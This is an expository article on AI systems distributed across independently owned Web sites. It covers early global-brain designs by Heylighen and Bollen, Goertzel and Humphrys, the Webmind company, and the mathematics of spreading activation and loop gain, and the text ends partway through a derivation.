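# AI systems spread over many independent Web sites: how they work, coordinate, and can be controlled and monitored

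## The idea of the Web as a brain

An AI system spread over many independent Web sites is a set of programs that run on servers with different owners and work out answers together. The programs exchange messages, search one another's stored data and pass signals along the links between them, so no single machine does all the reasoning. Researchers in artificial intelligence and in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies) published early designs for such systems between 1996 and 2001. Most of these designs started from a comparison between the World Wide Web and a brain, and much of the vocabulary still comes from that comparison.

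The wider idea is called the "global brain". *Conceptions of a Global Brain* (Heylighen, 2012) uses the term for the network that people form with their computers, knowledge bases and communication links, insofar as that network makes decisions, solves problems and learns as a brain does. Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist in Brussels who worked on one of the early designs, adds that no person, organisation or machine controls this network.

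### The basic terms

In *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*, Heylighen and Bollen (1996) imagine a dog that keeps licking the mirror at home. Its owner wonders whether this is a disease or just something dogs do, so she types "dog", "licking" and "mirror" into a search program. To extend their example, suppose that a veterinary clinic and a university's zoology department both have information that could help her.

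Each of them runs a *site*, a Web server or group of servers that is run by one owner and holds its own data and programs. A site's *store* is the documents, data or memory that it holds and lets others query. The clinic's store consists of articles on dog diseases, and the zoology department's includes a page about animals that like to touch glass surfaces. The university sets the rules for the zoology server and several hundred other machines, keeps their logs and can switch any of them off. Together these machines form one *administrative domain*. The clinic's computers belong to another, so the vet can take down her own articles but has no control over the zoology page.

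A plain keyword search may well miss that page, because its text is about animals, touching and glass. Heylighen and Bollen describe a remedy that treats the Web as a network of *nodes*. A node is any item that can be active, whether a page, a concept or a running process. A *link* leads from one node to another and has a numerical weight that measures how strongly the first node passes activation to the second. A node's *activation* is also a number, and it measures how relevant the node is at the moment.

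In an example with invented numbers, "dog", "licking" and "mirror" each start with an activation of 1. "Dog" passes half of its activation to "animal", "licking" to "touching" and "mirror" to "glass", so these three concepts each have an activation of 0.5. If each links to the zoology page with a weight of 0.8, the page receives 0.4 from each, or 1.2 in all. A page on window cleaning that only "glass" links to, with the same weight, receives 0.4. The zoology page ranks higher although it contains none of the words that the owner typed.

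This procedure is called spreading activation, and specialists in information retrieval were already writing about it in the 1980s. The global-brain designers wanted to run it across distant servers with separate owners. If the node for "glass" is on the clinic's server and the page is on the university's, the clinic's server has to send the value 0.4 as a message, and the university's server has to accept it.

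### Hypertext and associative memory

Hypertext is text with links that call up other documents. In associative memory, one item brings up another through a connection between them, without needing a label or an address. In *Towards a Global Brain*, Peter Russell, a British writer trained in physics and computer science, gives the example of seeing a dog, which reminds him of his own dog and the need to call the vet, and then of a vet in a television series. A reader who clicks from page to page moves in much the same way. Heylighen, in *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain*, considers this similarity between links and mental associations the core of the analogy between the Web and a brain.

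Another argument for comparing the Web to a brain was that both can connect distant items in a few steps. In *The Global Brain as an Emergent Structure from the Worldwide Computing Network* (1995), the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress and his co-author Cathleen Barczys pointed out that a faint cue such as a smell can bring back a long and complicated memory. They attributed this to the dense connections between neurons. If every neuron connects to between 1,000 and 10,000 others, a signal needs only about two to four steps to reach any neuron in the cortex. They thought that knowledge was connected in a similar way. Someone who starts from the latest technical article and follows its references back should need no more than about five levels to become a passable expert on a specific problem, and the links that researchers were then putting on their Web pages would make such paths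 quick to follow.

The Web was already a distributed memory. Unlike a single library catalogue, its linked documents can sit on different computers around the world and be looked after by different people, as Heylighen and Bollen stressed.

The comparison was a loose account of thinking, though, and its own advocates said so. Heylighen conceded that activation on the Web follows a single line, as a reader moves from one link to the next, whereas in a brain it goes down many paths at once. An ordinary hyperlink carries no weight, and a page does nothing until a reader or a program fetches it. The Web also did not learn by itself. In a brain, concepts that often occur together become more strongly connected, a principle known as Hebb's rule. On the Web of 1996, people added links by hand, using their own judgement, and Heylighen and Bollen found the result "mostly labyrinthine".

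Programs that did search in parallel or spread activation typically ran on one computer that held an index of the linked documents. The processing that came closest to thinking therefore usually had a single owner, even though the documents that served as memory belonged to many.

The advocates also disagreed about what the neurons were. For Russell, they were people. For Mayer-Kress and Barczys, each neuron was a user together with a workstation, the nerve fibres were cables and satellite links, and the signals were data packets. The mathematician and AI researcher Ben Goertzel treated each Web page as a potential neuron and each link as a potential synapse, but he warned against taking this too literally and suggested that a page is more like a cluster of neurons. These differences affect what has to be built. If people are the neurons, the network thinks when they talk to each other, and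 no new software is strictly necessary, whereas somebody has to write programs to make pages active.

### From the social organism to the designs of 1996

Comparisons between society and a living body go back to antiquity. The nineteenth-century philosopher Herbert Spencer built his sociology on one, but he did not extend it to the brain. He wrote that consciousness is concentrated in a small part of an animal's body but spread through all the members of a society. In the 1930s Paul Otlet, a Belgian pioneer of documentation, and the novelist H. G. Wells imagined a worldwide store of knowledge that anyone could consult, which Wells called a "world brain". The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin wrote of a "noosphere", a layer of thought and communication around the planet. Heylighen, who recounts this history, regards all of these ideas as inspiring metaphors with serious gaps.

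Valentin Turchin, a Soviet computer scientist, came closer to a theory. In *The Phenomenon of Science*, Turchin (1977) built an account of evolution, from the first cells to modern science, around the "metasystem transition". *The Metasystem Transition*, a Principia Cybernetica Web entry that he later wrote with Cliff Joslyn, defines it as the uniting of some number of copies of a system S, possibly with variations, into a new system S′ that also contains a mechanism for controlling how the copies behave and how new ones are produced. S′ is then a metasystem with respect to S. The standard example is cells joining into an organism. Other examples are conscripts being formed into an army and the step from the mechanical calculator, whose highest function is arithmetic, to the computer, in which a program controls what arithmetic is done.

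If every Web site is controlled by its own owner, it is unclear what would serve as the additional mechanism the definition requires. On Turchin and Joslyn's account, control in the earliest multicellular organisms amounted to little more than holding the cells together, and no separate part of the body exercised it. A metasystem without a central controller is therefore possible in their terms, but it still needs some form of control, and adding links does not provide it. Turchin expected people to join into a "super-being" through direct connections between their nervous systems, a prospect that later led to argument over whether such a being would be sane and its members free.

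Russell's book gave the idea its popular name. He had watched one computer send commands to another at Cambridge in 1970, and a few years later he read James Lovelock's suggestion that life on Earth regulates itself as a single system. He decided that humanity's part in that system was to process information. Russell (2007) recalls in the *Preface* to the third edition that the book came out in 1982 as *The Awakening Earth* in Britain and *The Global Brain* in the United States. His main argument was that systems had moved to a new level of organisation when they reached roughly ten billion tightly coupled units, and that the human population was getting near that figure.

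Russell had treated computers only as carriers of messages between people. Mayer-Kress and Barczys adapted his argument to include computers as units that process information alongside people. They expected a global brain to emerge once the network had enough nodes, enough connections of the right kind and enough activity.

Heylighen calls the numerical argument a coarse analogy and objects that the brain has about 100 billion neurons, ten times the supposed threshold. This correction weakens Russell's argument, because he compared the world's population with the number of nerve cells in the whole brain. It matters less for Mayer-Kress and Barczys, who counted only the cortex. Heylighen also makes a stronger objection, which applies to all of them, that reaching a certain number does not explain how or why a new level of organisation would form.

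By 1996, researchers had proposed specific mechanisms. Heylighen and his student Johan Bollen described a Web whose links would strengthen with use and whose search agents would spread activation from page to page. Goertzel proposed a "WorldWideBrain" made of intelligent programs on many machines. Proponents of the two approaches met that year and founded the Global Brain Group, a discussion circle that Turchin, Russell and Mayer-Kress joined.

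### Clever parts and clever organisation

Goertzel's most useful contribution to the basic vocabulary is the distinction between a Web that contains intelligent agents and a Web mind. *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence*, his essay from about the same time, describes an "Active Web" that was then just beginning, in which small programs run inside Web pages and software agents move around the network doing tasks for their owners. Some of these agents might be quite intelligent, but the Web would still be only the place where they operate. A Web mind, as he uses the term, exists when the activities of many agents fit together so that memory and thought appear in the whole, without anyone having programmed them into a part.

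Adding more agents does not bring this about. Goertzel compares it to wiring pieces of cortex together at random and hoping for a working brain. An intelligent system needs "not only clever parts, but also clever organization". He is right, and it follows that a busy network need not eventually become intelligent. He describes the population of programs locking into a self-organising pattern, a "structured strange attractor", but this description would not help an engineer with access to the machines decide whether it had happened.

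Goertzel wanted to use the Web for its computing power. No single computer of the time came near a brain, and a giant one built for the purpose would become outdated too quickly. A machine of 100,000 top chips begun in 1996 and finished in 1999 would by then match 25,000 of the newest chips, and by 2002 only about 6,500. A network avoids this problem because its owners keep replacing their own machines. This argument is now much weaker, since single companies run very large AI systems in their own data centres. Goertzel had allowed for that, writing that a truly intelligent agent might one day live on the Web once computers were powerful enough. The remaining reason to use the Web, which he did not rely on, is that data and the authority to act on it still belong to many different owners.

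Mark Humphrys, a computer scientist at Dublin City University, objected more bluntly in *Distributing a Mind on the Internet* (2001). He complained that talk of global intelligence usually meant the intelligence of the people online and the pages they wrote, or at most something implicit in the hyperlinks. He thought claims that the network itself might be intelligent rested on vague and unconvincing analogies with the brain. He argued that a real network mind needs "a network of AI programs rather than a network of pages and links".

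Humphrys's criticism is surely right about hypertext alone, because a link between two static pages does no computation. It is less fair to the people he cites. He groups Goertzel with the hyperlink proposals, but Goertzel planned for pages to contain running code and for his Web mind to consist of interacting agents. Heylighen and Bollen's design also had agents. The three designs are therefore closer on the need for programs at the nodes than he suggests. They differ in how the programs should combine, and Humphrys proposed letting independently written "minds" compete for control of one body.

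### Who owns the machines, and where the answer forms

Three arrangements are called distributed AI, but these designers wanted only one of them. The dog owner's question can illustrate the difference.

In the simplest arrangement, a search company answers a user's question from an index spread over thousands of its own computers. The company wrote the rules, keeps all the logs and can stop every machine. This is *one owner's program on many machines*, and it is a single administrative domain even if the machines are in many buildings.

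The clinic's program might instead send a query to the zoology department's server, get a page back and work out what to tell her. Two owners now take part, and one may pay the other, but the clinic's program does the reasoning and the university is a supplier. This *trade in services* is the arrangement widely deployed today. An online shop works this way when it uses a bank's server to take a payment and a courier's server to get a delivery date. Newer protocols that let one company's AI agent find and call another's make the suppliers more capable, but don't by themselves change the arrangement.

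Only *one reasoning process with many owners* is an AI system spread over independent sites in the full sense. The clinic's and the university's programs would exchange partial results, each changing what the other did next, until they reached an answer. Both domains would hold intermediate values, so neither owner could reconstruct from its own logs alone how the programs reached the answer. Neither could stop the whole process by switching off its own part, unless the other parts depended on it.

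Humphrys distinguishes this idea from multi-agent systems, where, he notes, researchers usually give each mind its own body and study how the bodies coordinate. In his scheme, many minds, on servers with different authors, share one body. Each mind receives the same description of the world and suggests an action, and another server picks the one that the body carries out. They are parts of one mind because they all contribute to a single decision.

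This is not sharply distinct from ordinary trade, because a supplier may call suppliers of its own, and those may call others. Humphrys expected his network to grow this way, with servers calling other servers. It did not trouble him that each connection would make sense to the person who set it up while nobody would need to understand the whole network.

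## Three designs for one mind on many sites

Heylighen and Bollen, Goertzel, and Humphrys all wanted one reasoning process to run across sites with many owners. They disagreed about what should pass between sites, which determines how much each owner has to trust strangers. In Heylighen and Bollen's design, owners let visiting programs run on their servers. In Goertzel's, they let outside signals change what their programs do. Humphrys's design asks much less of owners, because a site only has to answer short requests.

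### Travelling agents

Heylighen and Bollen proposed that a Web search travel as an agent, a small program that moves from server to server, makes its own choices and represents its user's interests. The search would then no longer depend on one computer with a central index. They compare it to a bat's call, which goes out in all directions and comes back only from objects that reflect it. The bat finds its prey without flying to every possible spot, and the user likewise doesn't have to visit every page.

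The dog owner's agent would start with a weighted list of keywords and a limited supply of activation. At each page it scores the text against the keywords. If several links look worth following, it makes a copy of itself for each and divides its activation among the copies. Each copy's share depends on the strength of its link and the score of the page it starts from. Each copy then does the same at the next page.

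When two copies reach the same page by different routes, their activations add up, as they did for the zoology page. The dog owner receives the highest-scoring pages. A copy stops copying itself once its activation falls below a threshold, and the user might get a starting supply of activation in proportion to the computing resources she is willing to spend. Heylighen and Bollen wanted these limits because agents that copied themselves freely could spread through the network like an epidemic.

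The dog owner controls the keywords and the starting supply, and the links on each site determine where the copies go next. No central program picks the answer. The agent can also adjust its own criteria. If many of the documents she opens contain the word "pet", it may add that word to her keywords and suggest a new search. It can also tell the sites which documents belong together, so that the sites can strengthen the links between those documents.

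Adding up activations is easy on a single computer, but harder when the copies arrive from different servers. One copy may reach the university's server a minute before another, so the server has to keep a running total for the query and needs a rule for how long to wait. If the first copy leaves before the second arrives, it will have divided up an activation that was too small. The university also has to run a program that a stranger wrote, and if it refuses, its pages drop out of the search.

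Heylighen and Bollen expected such a Web to do more than search. If links had distinct types, such as "is a" or "has part", agents could answer a request for all diseases that attack non-carnivorous pet mammals. The Web might also discover rules. If most documented dogs that licked mirrors had a particular nervous disease, it could infer that mirror-licking is a symptom, even though nobody had entered that rule. They are much less specific about how this would work. They list possible methods, including statistical analysis and genetic algorithms, but concede that nobody had yet integrated them.

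The travelling agents remained a proposal. The experiment Heylighen and Bollen report tested a different part of their design, the strengthening of links with use, on a web of words initially linked at random.

### WebMind and MindSites

Goertzel wanted the pages themselves to be active. His design, WebMind, applies his psynet model, in which a mind is a network of processes that recognise patterns in one another and can transform, create or destroy one another. He called these processes "magicians". In WebMind, a magician represents either a Web page or a pattern among pages. One magician might represent the clinic's article on skin diseases in dogs, and another might represent the category "veterinary medicine", which WebMind had formed from many such articles.

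In Goertzel's design, a new page moves around the network until it finds a place near pages with related content. Activation then spreads from it along its links, and any magician that becomes highly active starts to search for further links. Older pages also move from time to time to improve their positions. WebMind keeps the hyperlinks that people made and adds its own weighted links.

He gives each of these steps a psychological name. The arrival of a page is "perception", sending a collection of pages to another system is "action", and "attention" is a feedback loop in which pages and categories keep each other active. The names add little to the mechanism, which is roughly an index that keeps reorganising itself while activation spreads through it.

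Nobody controls the Web, so nobody could install WebMind on all of it. Goertzel proposed that sites adopt the design one by one. Each site that did would be a *MindSite*, and the MindSites together would work as one large WebMind. Activation would pass from magicians on one site to magicians on another, and the search for a page's new links would cover related sites as well as its own.

A MindSite can't hold a copy of every other site, so it keeps a simplified model of each one it deals with. In Goertzel's example, the University of Western Australia's MindSite has an index summarising the kind of information on the University of South Australia's MindSite, and uses it to decide whether that site is worth searching.

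Each MindSite would also estimate how other sites model it. Site A records all the pages that site B sends it and compares their average content with what it knows of B's content as a whole. The difference is A's estimate of B's picture of A. If the clinic's store is mostly about diseases but the pages it sends to the zoology department are mostly about behaviour, the department's MindSite infers that the clinic treats it as a source on behaviour. It can then save time by directing the clinic's searches to its behaviour pages first. Goertzel compares this to talking about the band Sonic Youth, rather than network protocols, with someone who likes rock music and has no interest in computers.

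A site would end up with many such pictures of itself, and he expected them to fall into a few clusters, which he called "subselves". His own website had his theories of the mind, his science fiction and some pages about the actress Julie Delpy. Visitors tended to come for one of the three, so the site would have three subselves, each with its own way of handling incoming searches.

B's pages are weak evidence of B's opinion. Site A has only a simplified model of B, so part of the difference it measures may be an error in the model. The clinic may also have sent several pages on behaviour because of one unusual patient. The estimate may also become self-confirming. Once the zoology site steers the clinic's searches towards behaviour, the clinic will find most of its new links there and have less reason to look at anything else on the site.

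This design comes closest of the three to a single reasoning process with many owners. Every site would hold part of the intermediate results, and no central program would choose the answer. It also needs the most traffic, because sites would have to exchange activation continuously rather than once per question.

Goertzel soon drew back from this. *WebMind*, his white paper for the company he founded to build the system, distinguishes between machines by the speed of their connection. Machines on a company's internal network would form a single thinking unit, with one or more dedicated machines as its "cortex". Machines joined by the slower Internet would interact more as separate people do, exchanging questions, answers and pieces of knowledge. That is a sensible engineering decision, but it puts the boundary of the mind roughly at the boundary of the administrative domain. The exchange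 between companies then looks much more like trade in services than like the working of one mind.

### The World-Wide-Mind

Humphrys thought AI was too big a problem for any single laboratory, and that laboratories would never agree on how to divide it up. They also rarely reused each other's programs, because installing them was so much trouble. In *The World-Wide-Mind*, the first full description of his scheme, Humphrys (2001) remarks that a typical research robot is inactive 90 per cent of the time and that few people other than its makers get to use it. People already used documents and programs on remote Web servers without installing anything, so he suggested doing the same with the parts of a mind.

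The minds that share a body in his scheme can be very simple programs. The scheme has these types of server:

- A *World server* holds a simulated environment, or a real robot, together with the body that acts in it. It reports the current state, x, and carries out an action, a.
- A *Mind server* receives x and returns a suggested action. It can use any method, and its author need not publish how it works.
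- An *Action Selection server* passes x to several Mind servers, collects their suggestions and produces one winning action.

Like an ordinary Mind server, an Action Selection server receives a state x and returns an action a, so it can compete with other servers under another selection server. People can build large hierarchies this way. A programmer could also write a small wrapper that follows one existing mind in certain situations and a different one in all others, without understanding either of them. Humphrys expected many of the parts to overlap or conflict and saw no need to prevent it.

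If the selection server only received a list of suggested actions, it could do little more than pick the most popular one. Humphrys therefore lets minds attach numbers to their suggestions. The *Q-value*, Qᵢ(x, a), is the value that mind i expects from action a in state x, measured by its own goal. The *W-value* is how bad it would be for mind i to lose the competition. If its preferred action is aᵢ and the body carries out a instead, the loss is

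Qᵢ(x, aᵢ) − Qᵢ(x, a).

Suppose that two minds share the body of a simulated animal, one written to find food and one to avoid predators. There is food nearby, and also a predator. The food mind gives eating a Q-value of 10 and running away a Q-value of 8. The predator mind gives running away 5 and eating 0. A selection server that simply followed the highest Q-value would make the animal eat. But the food mind loses only 2 if the animal runs, whereas the predator mind loses 5 if it eats, so a server that tried to keep the worst loss small would make it run. (The numbers are invented.)

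The W-value is useful because it takes account of the alternatives. However, comparing W-values works only if the two minds measure value on comparable scales, which is hard to ensure when their programmers have never met. An owner could also inflate the numbers deliberately.

A client program on the user's side connects everything. It first asks each server to start a new run and receives an identification number, since the same server may be taking part in many other runs at once. It then repeats a short loop:

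1. It asks the World server for the current state, x.
2. It sends x to the top-level Mind server and receives an action, a.
3. It sends a to the World server, which carries it out and returns the new state, y.
4. It reports y to the Mind server, so that a mind that learns can see what came of the action.

Each of these steps is an ordinary Web request that ends when the reply arrives. The server may receive the next request at any time or not at all. Humphrys chose this method so that AI researchers would need to learn almost nothing about networks to take part. He also let the people who run the servers choose the format of states and actions. This makes it easy to add a new world, but a mind only works in worlds whose format it can read.

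Some servers will be slow or gone. Humphrys had earlier studied how a mind made of many competing parts could survive brain damage, and he pointed out that a broken link is the same problem. The selection server can query all the minds at once, wait for a fixed time and choose among the replies it has received.

### Comparing the designs

The table compares the designs. Humphrys dealt directly with the loss of a site, but the last row's entries for the other two designs are inferences from how those designs work.

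| | Travelling agents (1996) | WebMind and MindSites | World-Wide-Mind (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What moves between sites | Copies of a search program, each with a share of the activation | Activation, searches for links, and pages | States, suggested actions and numerical weights |
| Where the state is kept | In the travelling copies, and in totals for pages that several copies reach | In the magicians and links on every site | In the World server, and in each Mind server's memory of the run |
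| Who arbitrates | Nobody; the user's agent ranks pages by score | Nobody; the most active magicians have the most influence | An Action Selection server |
| What happens when a site vanishes | Copies on the site are lost with their activation, and the others carry on | Its pages and patterns are lost, and other sites are left with dead links and an outdated model of it | The remaining minds carry on, but the run stops if the World server or the top-level Mind server is lost |

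The World-Wide-Mind is the least brain-like of these designs and by far the easiest to build. Minds that compete under an Action Selection server don't communicate directly, so the others can still answer if one fails, although a mind that calls other minds depends on their replies. The drawback is that one server has to make each decision. Many minds may be able to substitute for one another, but a run depends on a single World server, a single top-level mind and the client. Humphrys's scheme only just qualifies as one reasoning process with many owners, because competing minds affect one another mainly through the body's actions, and a mind that calls another uses it for suggestions.

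### The Webmind company

Goertzel first tried to program the psynet model in 1994. The network was small and did nothing interesting. In August 1997 he and his partners incorporated Intelligenesis, which later became Webmind Inc., and started over in Java. *Digital Intuition*, by Goertzel, Wang and colleagues, gives an unusually frank history of what followed.

By 1998 Goertzel's team had found two problems with early versions. Getting the software to run properly across several machines was a very big job in itself, and a small set of general-purpose nodes and links was not going to produce intelligence with the memory and processing power they had. So they added specialised modules for reasoning, language, numerical data and other tasks, and later had to rewrite the core of the system because the original could not support them all. The team was now building many of the structures of a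 mind by hand, which was a considerable change from the 1996 design. Goertzel had hoped that these structures would largely organise themselves.

The system kept the idea of spreading activation. When a user asked a question, the software created a node for it and sent out small programs that linked this node to others. Activation spread through the network from the question's node, and after a certain time the most active relevant nodes were the answer. Any shared network of this kind has to keep the activation from different questions separate, and the company had a proprietary method for doing this.

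*The Webmind AI Engine* (Goertzel, 2001) reports that the team had 50 scientists and engineers on four continents at its peak. At the start of 2001 they completed version 0.5, the first in which all the modules worked together. Goertzel and colleagues put its size at millions of nodes and billions of links. They also report that it had hundreds of parameters, which affected each other in complicated ways, and that it was too slow and needed too many machines to be useful in most products. For the same reason, the team had not tested all of the system's processes in realistic situations.

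They nevertheless estimated that they had written 85 to 90 per cent of the code for "real AI". This figure is hard to interpret because most of the remaining work was testing, tuning and teaching, which would have shown whether the system could think.

The company's most striking published results were in predicting financial markets. In its white paper, the company reported that Webmind correctly predicted the direction of the Dow Jones index 63.5 per cent of the time from numerical data alone, and 90 per cent of the time when it also analysed news text. For US Treasury bond futures, adding news text raised accuracy from 53.7 to 68.2 per cent. These are the company's own figures, published to attract customers, and the reported profits came from simulated trades. Traders normally fall far short of 90 per cent accuracy on the daily direction of a major stock index, so the result needs independent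 confirmation before anyone relies on it. Even if correct, it would support combining text with numbers but would not show that a mind can run across many sites. The company itself found that a simpler program could make the predictions without the full engine.

Webmind Inc. collapsed in late March 2001, during the slump that ended many technology start-ups, and was filing for bankruptcy by April. Several dozen of its AI staff kept working without pay while Goertzel looked for money. He believed they could finish the first full version in 18 to 24 months with funding.

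Webworld was the part of the system closest to the original vision. Goertzel describes it as a lighter version of the engine that could run on ordinary computers with slow connections. The main system would give it heavy learning tasks that were not urgent, and thousands or even millions of machines might share the work. Webworld would have run on other people's hardware but served one company's program.

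There is no sign that Webworld or the MindSite network ever ran on machines with independent owners. The company's engine passed activation between machines that the company controlled. But spreading activation between different owners' sites and the method for a site to infer how others see it both seem never to have got beyond the design.

Goertzel later returned to the idea of a network with many owners in SingularityNET, a marketplace he co-founded in 2017 where developers offer AI programs for others to call and pay for. A program that calls several others and combines their answers could be the start of something closer to a shared mind, but buying services doesn't provide the organisation that Goertzel had said a mind would need.

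### Minds by hundreds of authors

Humphrys's scheme ran on a small scale. His collaborator Ciarán O'Leary gave a class of final-year computer science students the standard exercise of writing a program to stack numbered blocks in order. One World server presented the blocks, and each student wrote a Mind server to move them. O'Leary and Humphrys tested the resulting ten minds ten times each on three versions of the problem (*Building a hybrid Society of Mind using components from ten different authors*).

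The best three minds solved 97 per cent of their tests, and the worst solved 3 per cent. Some failures came from mistakes in the students' code and others from communication errors on the network. O'Leary and Humphrys then combined the minds in two ways. The first combination used the best mind until it failed, then switched to the second best, and so on. The second recorded the conditions under which each mind had succeeded and chose at random among the minds that suited the current state, favouring those with more successes. Both combinations solved every test, but on the largest version, with fifteen blocks, the second needed an average of 200 moves, compared with 51 for the first.

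This is good evidence that a society of minds can survive the failure of its members, but weak evidence that it is cleverer than they are. The best mind had failed only one of its 30 tests, which left very little room for improvement, and the first combination used that mind 97 per cent of the time. The second combination did much worse on moves because it kept handing control to other programs, several of which were less good. O'Leary and Humphrys accept this, and note that combining minds can improve the score only if one mind makes up for another's weaknesses.

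*Constructing an animat mind using 505 sub-minds from 234 different authors*, by O'Leary, Humphrys and Walshe, describes a harder problem that gave more room for this. A simulated animal has to find food and water, avoid predators, get home at night and mate as often as possible, choosing from 35 actions at each moment. Two classes of undergraduates wrote most of the minds, and a public scoreboard encouraged them to improve their programs and build on each other's. When the paper was written, the most successful mind combined two existing ones, each the best at one of the animal's two main goals.

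The result supports Humphrys's main claim, that people can make a better mind out of parts they don't understand, but the minds were not tested enough. The scoreboard held 4,684 runs, about nine for each mind, whereas the researcher who created the simulated world had tested each of his methods 1,650 times. The scoreboard also ranked single runs, so a mind could reach the top through one lucky game. O'Leary and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

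Neither experiment used W-values, which were supposed to let strangers' programs compete on the merits of each situation. The combinations in the blocks exercise relied on records of past performance, and the minds for the simulated animal sent no weights with their actions.

Most of the 234 authors were students on the same courses, with the same instructions and teachers, so they should not be counted as 234 independent owners. O'Leary and Humphrys listed a society with authors from different institutions as a plan for the future. The experiments showed that separately written programs could work together through Web requests, but they did not test what happens when owners have different rules or interests, or when one of them withdraws.

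Speed was another obstacle. Even with a single mind, a run of 200 moves takes at least 400 requests over the network, and a selection server multiplies that number by consulting several minds. In *A High-Speed Architecture for Building Hybrid Minds*, Mac Fhearaí, Humphrys and Walshe (2011) aimed to make the system much faster. *Assembling Hybrid Minds*, another text from the project, says that developing and testing are quicker on a local machine, but predicts that larger combinations will eventually have to be spread over several machines.

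The later versions moved towards a central site. Pendlebury, Humphrys and Walshe (2012), in *Massively Multi-Author Hybrid Artificial Intelligence*, present what they call the latest in a series of prototypes. A visitor chooses a mind from a list in a Web browser, and the system creates new copies of the mind and the world and runs them together. Pendlebury and colleagues describe the worlds as hosted on the World-Wide-Mind server, whereas the 2001 plan left each world with its author.

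On his page of *World-Wide-Mind publications*, Humphrys says the dream was "finally realised" on 12 February 2018 with the launch of Ancient Brain, a website where people open an account and write code. If so, only the part about reusing other people's programs came true. A shared site makes reuse far easier because there is nothing to install and fewer links can break, but it also lets one operator set the rules and switch everything off.

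## How activation spreads, and when it runs away

Two of the three designs depend on spreading activation. Heylighen and Bollen's agents would carry it from page to page, and Goertzel's MindSites would exchange it continuously. Activation is easy to calculate by hand for a few pages, but on a large network whose links form loops, it may grow without limit or settle into a pattern that has little to do with the question.

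### The rule

Most versions of the procedure are variants of one equation:

x = s + dWᵀx

Here s lists each node's starting activation, which is positive for the nodes where a search starts and 0 for all others. The list x holds the final activations in the same order. W is a table of link weights, in which row i, column j holds the weight of the link from node i to node j, or 0 if there is no such link. The superscript T swaps the table's rows and columns, so that each node sums over its incoming links. The decay factor d is the share of activation that survives each step. A node's final activation is therefore its starting activation plus d times the weighted sum of the final activations of the nodes that link to it.

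In another example from Heylighen and Bollen, someone searches for "pet" and "disease". Suppose that both search words start at 1, that d is 0.5 and that the network has these links (the weights are invented):

- "pet" links to "animal" (0.6) and to a veterinary page (0.4)
- "disease" links to the veterinary page (0.5) and to a page on human health (0.5)
- "animal" links to the veterinary page (1.0)

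"Animal" receives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, and the human-health page receives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The veterinary page has three incoming links, so it receives 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.5 + 1.0 × 0.30) = 0.60 and ranks first. A quarter of its score came through "animal", which the user did not type.

Since x appears on both sides of the equation, a program usually starts with s and applies the rule repeatedly. After one pass the veterinary page has 0.45, all directly from the two search words. The second pass adds the 0.15 that comes through "animal", and a third pass changes nothing.

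Bollen (1998), in *Finding words through spreading activation*, put a small working version on the Web. It used the network of 150 nouns from his and Heylighen's experiment, in which links strengthened with use. When a visitor selected "paper" and "education", the most active word was "book", and "control" and "society" led to "government". The whole network was on one server.

Heylighen suggested in *From World-Wide Web to Super-Brain*, on Principia Cybernetica Web, that if no search result is good enough, the closest ones should become the sources for another round. In the equation, this means replacing s and starting again.

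### When the answer stops depending on the question

The example was finished after two passes because its links contain no loop. If there are loops, every pass adds something new, and x is an endless sum:

x = s + dWᵀs + (dWᵀ)²s + (dWᵀ)³s + …

The first term is the starting activation, the second is what arrives after one step, the third is what arrives after two, and so on. The sum is finite if the terms shrink fast enough. *Pure Spreading Activation is Pointless* (Berthold, Brandes and colleagues, 2009) gives the condition as d < 1/ρ(W), where ρ(W) is the spectral radius of the table of weights, roughly the factor by which one pass multiplies the activation in the long run. The solution is then x = (I − dWᵀ)⁻¹s, where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1.

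The title of Berthold and colleagues' paper refers to a simpler procedure, in which activation moves along the links at each step, with no decay and no renewal of the starting values. They show that on almost any well-connected network, each node's share of the total activation then approaches a fixed value that doesn't depend on what the user asked.

A network of four pages illustrates this. Pages A, B and C all link to one another, page D exchanges links only with C, and all the weights are 1. Wherever the activation starts, its proportions end up at about 1 for C, 0.85 each for A and B, and 0.46 for D. A search that starts from D therefore ranks D last. The rule above, with d = 0.3, gives a much more sensible result for the same search: 1.14 for D, 0.46 for C, and 0.20 each for A and B.

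Practical systems avoid the problem by restricting the spread. They stop after a few steps, block activation at nodes with very many links, follow only certain kinds of link or ignore nodes below a threshold. Programmers usually justify these restrictions as a way to save computing time, but Berthold and colleagues argue that they are needed for more than that, because without them a simple linear system would give everyone the same answer. On a network with many owners, each owner may set different restrictions. If the clinic stops activation after two steps and the university after five, the dog owner's results will depend partly on whose pages her search went through.

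*Node Similarities from Spreading Activation* (Thiel and Berthold, 2012) measures how fast activation from each starting node drifts towards a common pattern. Two nodes with similar speeds tend to have similar surroundings, even if they are far apart, so the method can pick out people who play the same role in different communities.

Some systems never settle. If each node is either on or off, depending on whether its input exceeds a threshold, and the links work equally in both directions, the network may end up alternating between two states forever.

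### Loop gain

Suppose the clinic's site and the university's site link to each other. The clinic multiplies what it receives by 0.5 and passes it to the university, which multiplies it by 2.1 and passes it back. (Both factors already include the decay.) The *loop gain* is the product of the factors on one trip round the loop, here 0.5 × 2.1 = 1.05. An activation of 1 at the clinic comes back as 1.05, then as 1.10, and after 100 trips as about 131. The returns also add up, so the clinic's total by then is over 2,700 and still growing.

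Each owner sets only one of the two factors, so neither can tell from their own settings whether the loop is stable. The clinic's factor looks safe, and the university's would do no harm if the clinic's were 0.4.

Solving the equation directly would not reveal that the activation grows without limit either. For the clinic, the equation is x = 1 + 1.05x, and its solution is −20. The activation never reaches that value, and a negative relevance has no meaning in this setting.

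If the university lowers its factor to 1.9, the gain falls to 0.95 and the clinic's total settles at 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. After 13 trips, the total is only about halfway there. A loop just below the limit is therefore stable, but it settles slowly and still magnifies a small signal, in this case twentyfold.

Checking loops one at a time can miss runaway activation. If the clinic has loops with two other sites, each with a gain of 0.6, either loop alone is harmless. Together they return 1.2 units of activation for every unit the clinic starts with, so the activation grows.

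### A limit that every site can apply

Activation cannot run away anywhere in the network if each site, over the course of a search, sends out at most a fixed share q of the activation it has received, where q is less than 1 and the limit applies to the total across all its outgoing links. This rule works without anyone having to know the network's loops.

To see why this is sufficient, let the search start with a total activation of S. The sites that receive it send out at most qS. The sites that receive this send out at most q²S, the next ones q³S, and so on. All the activation that sites ever receive therefore adds up to at most

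S + qS + q²S + q³S + … = S/(1 − q).

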